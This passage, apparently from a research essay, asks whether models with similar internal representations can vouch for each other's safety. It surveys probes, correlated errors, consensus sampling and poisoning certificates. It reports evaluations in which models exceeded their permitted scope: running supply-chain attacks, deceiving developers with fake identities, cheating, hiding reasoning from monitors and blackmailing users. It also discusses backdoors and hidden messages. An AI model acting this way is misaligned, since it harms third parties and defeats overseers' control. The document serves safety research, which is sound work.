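A model represents a norm if its activations carry enough information to tell which actions the norm forbids. It acts on the norm if that information makes it avoid those actions. When the safety property S is about behavior, the fixing premise (any model with the shared fact X also has S) needs a link between representing a norm and acting on it.

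A model's behaviour can be written as h(f(x)), where f(x) is its representation of a prompt x at some middle layer and h is everything the later layers do with it. Three models with exactly the same f could behave differently because they have different h. For example, if the score w·f(x) is above 2.5 for prompts that ask for help with a weapon and below 2.5 for all others, the first model might refuse when the score is above 2.5. The second might refuse when it is below 2.5, and so help only with weapons. The third might refuse only when the score is above 2.5 and the prompt is in English. All three would get perfect similarity scores at that layer, and a weapons probe would transfer between them without error.

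The second model would fail its first test. The third is more worrying, because if developers did all their safety training in English, it would do as well in training as the first model. The important question is therefore whether the training that makes f alike also makes h alike on inputs it didn't cover.

### Equal training results, different conduct

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that models that fit the same training data equally well need not behave alike, because the data underspecify the solution. Training data rule out bad solutions but usually leave many settings of the weights that fit equally well. Some of these settings solve the task in qualitatively different ways and can give different answers on inputs unlike the training data. They conclude that tests alone cannot provide assurance about a general system in wide use, and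 that researchers have to study its internal structure too.

They believe that differences in generalisation come from differences in internal algorithms and representations, but they do not prove it. If they are right, two models with the same internal algorithms and representations throughout would also generalise alike, so an argument from convergence might still work. But CKA or neighbour overlap at one layer measures only a small part of that internal structure.

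They also describe how learning could favour an unsafe solution. The argument uses singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's account of how Bayesian learners choose between solutions. Let u be a simple, misaligned solution and v a more complex, aligned one that fits the data slightly better. After n examples, the log-odds that the learner gives to u over v are approximately

n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n

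Here ℓ is the average loss, and λ measures complexity, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. The first term favours v because v fits better, and the second favours u because u is simpler. For illustration, suppose u's loss is higher by 0.001 per example and v's λ is higher by 10. The learner then favours u, the misaligned solution, until it has seen about 117,000 examples.

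Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to ordinary training, which is not Bayesian updating. If it does, that would weaken the safety argument, because Huh and colleagues gave the preference for simple solutions as one reason to expect convergence. If the simple solution is misaligned, the same preference would lead many models to that solution.

### Sixteen models and 800 problems

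*Convergence Without Understanding* tests whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. It studies 14 instruction-tuned language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each, and adds two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters to check the effect of scale. Each model answered 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The researchers recorded every layer's activations at the last token of each prompt and noted whether the answer was correct. They compared all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

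They did not measure reasoning directly, because they did not compare the steps models took to reach their answers. They inferred differences in reasoning from which problems each model solved, the layers at which similarity broke down, and what happened when they removed a signal that the models appeared to share.

To locate the breakdown, they trained linear probes on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where a probe beat chance as the start of the "post-decision" stage. CKA was high before that point and low after it, with a gap of more than 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average gap from 0.60 to 0.52.

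| Comparison | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | not reported |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 | not reported |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The drop after the decision is the paper's most important result for safety, but its size is uncertain. The CKA scores lack the calibration that Gröger and colleagues recommend. Unrelated Gaussian vectors from layers of d = 3,000 neurons would score about 0.79 on n = 800 problems, by the approximation d/(n + d). Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which lowers this chance level, but the chance level may differ between layers, which could explain part of the drop. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for "deep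 layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. It is easier to believe that similarity drops, since stitching also tends to work better in early and middle layers than in late ones.

This problem affects the results on difficulty less, because neighbour overlap shows the same pattern. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right. Two models' representations were also more alike when their answers differed (a CKA of 0.951) than when they matched (0.906). The researchers suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which leaves less room for differences in how each model processes it. In the six models they checked, attention was more spread out on harder problems, but this is only a correlation.

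Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic permits few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and they say it needs independent testing. If it is right, similar representations are most informative about behavior when a task leaves little choice of method. A model has many ways to decide how to answer a questionable request, and even for modular addition, networks learned two different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza.

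Neighbour overlap also shows that untrained networks are more similar to each other than trained ones. The researchers conclude that networks start out similar and training drives them apart. This is a problem for any version of X that is only a similarity score, because an untrained language model produces close to random text and has no tendency to refuse anything. Two models can therefore be as similar as trained models typically are without either of them refusing harmful requests.

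The last experiment tested whether models use the information they share. The researchers trained a probe on one model to predict when its answers would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then deleted the directions that the probe relied on. Only 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved. The researchers infer that the shared information about correctness plays little part in producing the answers. But the signal is weak, improving on guessing by only about three percentage points, so deleting it might change little even if the models use it.

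An auditor would still need to test whether deleting a probe's direction changes the model's refusals. The probe might detect harmful requests perfectly in a model whose refusals depend on something else, such as a list of alarming words. If the refusals stayed the same after the deletion, the probe would be a poor guide to when the model refuses.

These results matter less for monitors that detect dangerous requests than for monitors that predict what the model is about to do. The first kind can read the layers that encode the input, where the models' representations seem to be similar, while the second has to read later layers, where they seem to be least similar. Defining X closer to the output would make it more informative about behaviour, but fewer models are likely to share it.

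### Features that predict a harmful reply

The features most closely tied to safe conduct seem to be in the later layers. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model potentially harmful questions in eight languages and used other language models to judge whether the replies were harmful. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the five features in each layer whose activity best predicted a harmful reply, and the five that best predicted a harmless one. These features are evidence about disposition because the labels come from each model's replies, not from the wording of the question.

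The features for harmful replies and those for harmless replies were both most informative in the last third of the layers, for all eight languages in Qwen and Gemma and for five in Llama. The features are therefore in roughly the same place in all three models, but their arrangement differs. In most languages, the features for harmful replies peaked before those for harmless replies in Llama and Qwen, while Gemma had the opposite order in five of the eight. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the safety features also pointed in directions close to those that identify the language of the prompt, but in Gemma the two kinds of direction were mostly separate.

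In practice, switching off safety features could change the language of a reply as well as its harmfulness. An engineer who found a way to adjust refusals in one model without side effects could not assume that it would avoid them in another. The evidence for the differences in order is weak, though, because a majority of five languages out of eight could easily be chance. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also trained the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen themselves but used published ones for Gemma, which may explain some of Gemma's differences from the other two models.

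### Unrequested attacks by successive models

The tests of frontier models described below show how much behavioral tendencies vary among capable models, including successive models from one developer, which are probably more similar internally than most pairs. The tests did not measure representations, so they cannot show that two models with matching representations behaved differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told three OpenAI models in a simulated environment which systems they were allowed to attack. It counted how often they went beyond those systems and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive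 developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before acting, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning had noted that the reply was probably automated.

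AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and it warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The percentages also depend on skill as well as inclination. An older model might have attempted an attack and failed, so the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% could overstate the difference in inclination.

OpenAI's own tests rank Sol and Astra in the opposite order. After its agents broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many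 flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it, which makes Astra harder to monitor.

A developer has an interest in favourable results for a model it is releasing, but these results may all be correct. Whether a model stays within its limits could depend so much on the situation that neither model is safer in general. If so, "the model respects its limits" is too vague to serve as the safety property S. An auditor would have to specify the kind of task and the kind of limit, then defend the fixing premise separately for each combination. AISI also points out that a full assessment has to find failures that earlier models never showed.

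AISI also has evidence from outside a simulation. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of the runs, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. These counts aren't adjusted for how many runs each model took part in, and a model with more runs would have had more opportunities.

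### Traits that pass between related models

Some dispositions may depend on structure that only closely related models share. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" through training data that contain no mention of it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes the original finding by Cloud and colleagues that students trained on a teacher's number sequences could acquire its preferences, persona or misalignment, provided the two models started from the same initial weights.

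A small experiment shows how this is possible. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits, and has some extra outputs that play no part in this training. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student classifies digits well above chance, even though it never trained on images of them.

Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during its training, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the extra outputs. The teacher's extra outputs have then moved by about JΔ. The student starts where the teacher started, so its first step towards copying them goes in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

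Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so copying the extra outputs moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. If the student had different starting weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail. In this setting, Madl found that the angle between the student's first step and Δ predicted the amount of transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

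The trait passes through the data only because the student's weights respond to the data as the teacher's would. A student from another lineage, with different starting weights, would not be expected to learn the trait from the same numbers. This is evidence that the link between a trait and a model's other outputs can be specific to a lineage. Two lineages could still have the same trait, since developers could train it into both.

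In Madl's experiments with pretrained language models, some traits passed from teacher to student even though the two did not share an initialisation. He trained teachers to favour a named entity, such as a company, whose name is a single token. He then removed this token from everything the student was trained to match. The student's probability for the token still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level.

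His explanation is that related tokens have unembeddings that point in similar directions. A teacher that favours one company also gives slightly more probability to related words. The student copies those probabilities by moving its embeddings in the direction shared by the related words, which also raises the probability of the removed token. The effect almost disappeared when Madl made the token's unembedding orthogonal to those of its neighbours, but not when he made random changes of the same size.

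Separately trained models seem to arrange their vocabularies similarly enough for a teacher model to pass a bias to a student with a different initialisation. In this case, convergence helps a disposition pass between lineages, but the disposition is whatever bias the teacher had. Removing the biased word from the training data does not stop the transfer.

Madl also studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false statements. Students acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect even when the words that signal agreement or correction were removed from training. This trait depended mostly on the network's internal layers and only partly on a shared initialisation. All four audits he tried failed to detect it in two model families. Sycophancy is closer to the conduct that auditors worry about than a favourite company is, because it is a policy that depends on the situation. Similar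 vocabularies in two models would be little help in finding such a policy.

### Shared dispositions that are not safe

Dispositions do sometimes converge. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string by a permitted route. As The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports, all five sometimes used shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions instead:

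| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, a narrow range for models from two competing companies. AISI also reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the tendency is not limited to one task. This is better evidence that the models behave alike than any similarity score, but the behavior they share is breaking the rules. An auditor who treated agreement between different developers' models as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

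Models that share one disposition don't necessarily share another. Sol and GPT-5.5 cheated about equally often, but Sol completed supply-chain attacks in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

A defender of the fixing premise could reply that shared behaviour can also be good. If every developer trains its models to refuse the same requests, and shared representations make those requests easy to recognise, the models may well come to refuse alike. This is plausible for requests close to the training examples. But Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite several studies in which models that reliably refuse harmful requests in English give substantially more harmful replies in other languages, somewhat like the third model in the invented example, whose refusals worked only in English. The models' common refusals in English seem to depend on what developers trained them to do, so an auditor can't assume that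 the models will also refuse where they had little of that training.

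## If models fail in the same ways, what can their agreement guarantee?

When several models give the same answer, an auditor may take their agreement as evidence that the answer is right. Developers rely on the same idea when they have one model check another's work or have several models vote. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the models are wrong in the same cases. If converging models come to share faults as well as useful features, they will fail together more often, and a second model will catch fewer of the first one's mistakes.

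Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version on each input and acts on the majority's output. If each version fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, any two versions both fail on 0.01% of inputs.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

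Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs that people write independently need not fail independently. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on the input x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this as the difficulty of the input. The probability that two versions fail together follows in three steps:

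1. On a given input x, two versions chosen at random both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all inputs, this gives E[θ²].
3. By the definition of variance, E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Whenever difficulty varies, two versions will therefore fail together more often than the first term predicts, even if they were developed separately.

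Suppose that 2% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the other 98% cause no failures. A single version then fails with probability 0.01, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.0001. The model gives 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, 50 times higher. If one version has failed on an input, a second version has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

The same reasoning applies to a majority vote among three versions, which fails when at least two of them do. The table assumes that 2% of inputs are hard and shows the probability of failure for different shares of versions that fail on those inputs.

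| Share failing on hard inputs | One version | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0080 | 0.0070 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0003 |
| 60% | 0.0120 | 0.0130 | 0.0004 |

Voting barely improves accuracy here, and it lowers accuracy once more than half of the versions fail on the hard inputs. Adding versions would lower it further, because the majority would then be wrong on nearly every hard input.

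Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every version from one population. If two versions come from populations with different difficulties θ_A and θ_B, they fail together with probability E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance can be negative, so two versions with different weaknesses could fail together less often than independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a theory by Littlewood and Miller that allows for this when the differences in method are well chosen. An auditor who wants one model to check another should therefore look for two that tend to fail on different inputs, though convergence probably makes such pairs rarer.

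### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

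The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 inputs with joint failures.

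Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on whether the corner of the angle lies outside the other two points or between them.

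Choosing programmers from different universities did not prevent shared failures. One version from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second explanation would be worrying for frontier models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that AI companies evaluate their models on shared test suites, so faults those suites miss could survive in all of the models.

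Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that several versions can still bring useful gains even when their failures aren't independent. But an engineer would have to measure the gain, which becomes impractical at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems. For example, if two versions each fail once in 10,000 inputs, independence predicts a joint failure once in 100 million. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests with no joint failures.

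### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. They used the published answers from two leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
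|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. On Helm, their regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while being from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Choosing models from different developers is therefore a weak safeguard if the auditor also chooses the most accurate ones.

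The comparison with chance assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, but a well-written question often has one wrong option that would attract people too. This explains some of the agreement, but it doesn't help an auditor, because a question that misleads every model is what Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) describes. Errors in the answer key are a more serious objection. If the key is wrong, two good models may agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong, and this would happen more often as models became more accurate.

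Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the same tendency with a score that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is a poor measure. Their score, called CAPA, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the probability that the two models agree when each samples its answer from its output probabilities, averaged over the questions. c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are as accurate as the two being compared and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with five options. Then c_exp = 0.8² + 0.2² × ¼ = 0.65. If c_obs is 0.72, then κ = (0.72 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65)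 = 0.2.

Goel and colleagues computed κ for 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using a non-transformer architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

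The finding resembles the Platonic representation hypothesis, but it is about outputs, not internal representations. Goel and colleagues did not test whether similar representations cause similar mistakes. They also used only multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about how models fail in long conversations or when they act on a computer.

### What this does to votes and judges

Shared mistakes limit what a majority vote can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On questions that ask for numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*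 (2026) found that 30 small models were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

Results for computer code are a little better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems and found that voting brought less than half the gain expected if failures were independent. Combining different models worked better than using one model several times, but no combination beat the best single model. Voting can therefore improve on a typical version, but a developer who knows which model is best may gain nothing from it.

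A safety argument depends on how often every model fails at once, and the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, found that all the models in one test got the same 3.3% of questions wrong. A standard statistical model, fitted to the average pairwise correlation of 0.464, predicted 0.11%. This thirtyfold gap rests on few cases, and the paper says that its method of measuring the correlation overstates the gap. On a harder set of questions the gap was sixfold. Choosing one model per company did not remove it. Eckhardt and Lee anticipated the problem when they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe failures whose probability varies from input to input.

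A model that judges another model's answers misses the mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would also have given. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

Goel and colleagues found the same bias with free-text answers. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it was judging averaged 0.84. When they controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions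 and the Llama model 51%.

A panel of reference models would also fail to reveal any fault that all its members share with the model under audit. Adding more checks of the same kind may not help much. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each use a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 companies. With language models, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job.

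### Misconduct across developers

Models that make the same mistakes on exam questions won't necessarily misbehave in the same ways. The clearest evidence of shared misconduct is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put models in invented workplace situations. According to Fortune (2025), it tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes blackmailed users or helped with corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals in any other way. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for the leading models. The researchers argued that this consistency across companies points to a general risk rather than a quirk of one company's methods.

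The test itself may partly explain the consistency. Every model faced scenarios that Anthropic had designed to close off the ethical options, and Anthropic says that models preferred ethical means when they were available. At the time, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the researchers had looked for inputs with a high θ(x), so it isn't surprising that many models failed on them. We can't infer from these rates how often models would misbehave in ordinary work.

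The behaviour AISI found in its 2026 tests could likewise come from a disposition the models share or from the design of the tests. The five models that cheated were all working on the same set of tasks, and the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI catalogued came from repeated runs of a single challenge. A badly designed challenge or unclear limits could have prompted several models to do the same thing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the instructions, the tools and the reward while keeping the temptation the same. The behaviour should persist across these versions if it comes from a shared disposition, but not if it comes from the design of one test.

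Even if the set-up explains most of the agreement, a majority vote would have been no protection there. If three models each independently chose blackmail in 65% of runs, a majority would choose it in about 72% of runs. Independence would not have helped, because the models were not more likely to be right than wrong in situations like these, and independence improves a vote only when each model is.

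### A sampler that needs only some safe models

Some guarantees avoid the assumption of independent failure altogether. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models and assume that at least s of them are safe on the current prompt, without knowing which. The other models may behave in any way at all, and may even work together against the user. The method needs to be able to draw answers from each model and to compute the probability that each model gives to any answer. It works as follows:

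1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce a candidate answer y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and release y with the resulting probability.
4. If y is not released, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain, which means giving no answer.

An answer that only one model would give is therefore unlikely to get through. Suppose that there are three models, that s is 2, and that a programmer asks for a short piece of code. Answers A and B are harmless, and answer C contains a hidden security flaw. Model 3 is malicious and always gives C:

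| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Probability of release if proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.003 |

A system that picked a model at random would return C about a third of the time. With up to five rounds, consensus sampling returns C about 0.2% of the time and abstains about 5% of the time. Nobody has to recognise the flaw in C for this to work, which matters because Kalai and colleagues want to protect against dangers that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture.

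The guarantee is that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof is short:

1. A round proposes y with a probability equal to the average of all k models' probabilities. Multiplying by the ratio in step 3 of the procedure leaves the average of the s lowest, which is the probability that the round releases y.
2. The average of the s lowest can't be greater than the average over any particular s models, including the s safest.
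3. Summing over all unsafe answers, each round releases an unsafe answer with a probability no greater than the average risk of the s safest models.
4. There are at most R rounds, so the total is at most R times that risk.

In the example, the safe models' risk is 0.001 and R is 5, so the bound is 0.005. The proof doesn't assume independence, and it holds for every definition of "unsafe" at once. The same property means a malicious model can put at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information into one answer, or about 2.6 bits when R is 5. Repeated requests can leak more.

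### Why convergence both helps and hurts

The price of the guarantee is abstention, and this depends on how similar the safe models' outputs are. For two safe models, the overlap Δ is the sum over all answers of the lower of their two probabilities, so it is 1 if they have the same output distribution and 0 if they never give the same answer. With three models of which two are safe, the sampler abstains with probability at most

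(1 − Δ/2)ᴿ

With an overlap of 0.2, 22 rounds are enough to bring the chance of abstention below 10%, since 0.9ᴿ is about 0.098 at R = 22. But the bound on risk rises with each round, and at 22 rounds it is 22 times the safe models' average risk.

Convergence of outputs would therefore help, because more overlap means fewer rounds and a tighter bound. But language models can word the same thought in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between two models may shrink exponentially as answers get longer. Similar representations would not solve this, since two models can represent a request alike and still word their replies differently. Overlap is more plausible for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications, where there are few ways to write the answer.

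The main experiment used 30 picture prompts and three sources, one of which hid an invented credit card number in each picture. The sampler never returned a picture with a hidden number, but with only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The sampler's abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so their overlap was 1 by design, and the experiment didn't test overlap between different models. The results confirm that the procedure works as the theorem predicts, but the sampler might abstain far more often with separately trained models.

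The other weakness is the assumption that s models are safe on the prompt. If all the models would give an unsafe answer, the sampler will give one too. Common failures threaten this assumption as they threaten a vote. In the earlier example, where 2% of inputs defeat half of all versions, at least two of three versions fail on 1% of inputs. The assumption that two of the three are safe is therefore false on that 1%, which is as often as a single version fails.

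How likely this is depends on the threat. A backdoor, a hidden instruction that someone plants in a model during training, can defeat the guarantee only if it is in more than k − s models, which is hard to arrange across several companies. But an attack that bypasses one model's safety training often works on many others. This is probably more common when the models' representations are similar, because the attack can then exploit the same internal response in each. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to be more useful against backdoors.

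*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often and that malicious models can make it worse by giving safe answers a very low probability. It proposes a version that always answers. If every round fails, this version goes back to the rejected candidates and chooses the one to which certain models give the highest total probability. Its bound on the risk has the form

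Rμ + (1 − Z)ᴿρ

where μ is the safe models' average risk, Z is the probability that a round releases an answer, and ρ is the risk of the final choice among the rejected candidates. The paper treats the second term as negligible. But if the models overlap very little, Z is close to zero and (1 − Z)ᴿ is close to 1, so the bound on the total risk is little better than ρ, about which the theorem says almost nothing. This is the situation in which the original sampler would nearly always abstain. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, abstaining seems the better choice. The objection about malicious models also leaves the original bound intact, since that bound already allows the unsafe models to choose any probabilities.

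### A certificate from counting votes

An earlier guarantee protects a vote against tampering with the training data. Levine and Feizi (*Deep Partition Aggregation*, 2020) consider an attacker who adds or removes a limited number of training examples to change how a classifier labels some input. Their defence splits the training data into k parts and trains one classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any of the others. The classifiers then vote on each new input.

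Adding or removing one example changes only one part of the data, so it changes at most one classifier. Suppose 50 classifiers vote, and 30 choose "stop sign", 18 choose "speed limit" and two choose something else. The gap is 12 votes, and an attacker who controls one classifier can narrow it by at most two, by switching that classifier's vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit". Six changes to the training data can therefore produce a tie at 24 votes each. The result is certain to survive any six insertions or deletions if ties go to "stop sign", but only five if they go to "speed limit". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

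This certificate is a proof about a particular input, and it doesn't depend on why the classifiers agree. It would hold even if all 30 voted for "stop sign" because of the same quirk in how they learn. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by letting each example contribute to several classifiers in a controlled way.

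The proof requires someone to control how the training data reach each classifier. An auditor who polls models from different companies can't rely on vote counts in the same way, because these companies train on overlapping public data, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes. One poisoned web page could influence many of the models, so a gap of 12 votes wouldn't certify how many pages an attacker needs to poison to change the result.

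Even with separate data, the certificate shows only that the result is stable. If all 50 classifiers mistake a damaged stop sign for a speed limit sign, the gap is at its maximum, and the wrong answer is certain to remain unchanged through at least 24 insertions or deletions.

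## Can a group of similar models serve as the reference for auditing one?

Because models share failures, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but an auditor can still use it to learn what is usual. A sparse autoencoder for one language model can have tens of thousands of features, too many to study before each release. If most of a new model's features match ones that researchers have already examined in other models, the auditor can concentrate on the rest. The models already examined then serve as a reference panel for the new one.

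Using a panel of similar models as the reference for auditing a new one relies on two inferences: that features found only in the new model deserve inspection, and that features it shares with the panel don't need to be inspected again. An error in the first wastes some of the auditor's time on a harmless feature, but an error in the second leaves a shared fault in the model after release.

### One dictionary for the whole panel

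Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. They train one sparse dictionary, which they call an atlas, on k panel models at once. All the models read the same text, and at each position x in the text, model i supplies an activation vector hᵢ(x) from one chosen layer. A single encoder E reads all k vectors together and produces a code of K numbers, nearly all of them zero:

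z(x) = E(h₁(x), …, h_k(x))

Each model has its own decoder, a matrix Dᵢ that rebuilds the model's activations from the shared code:

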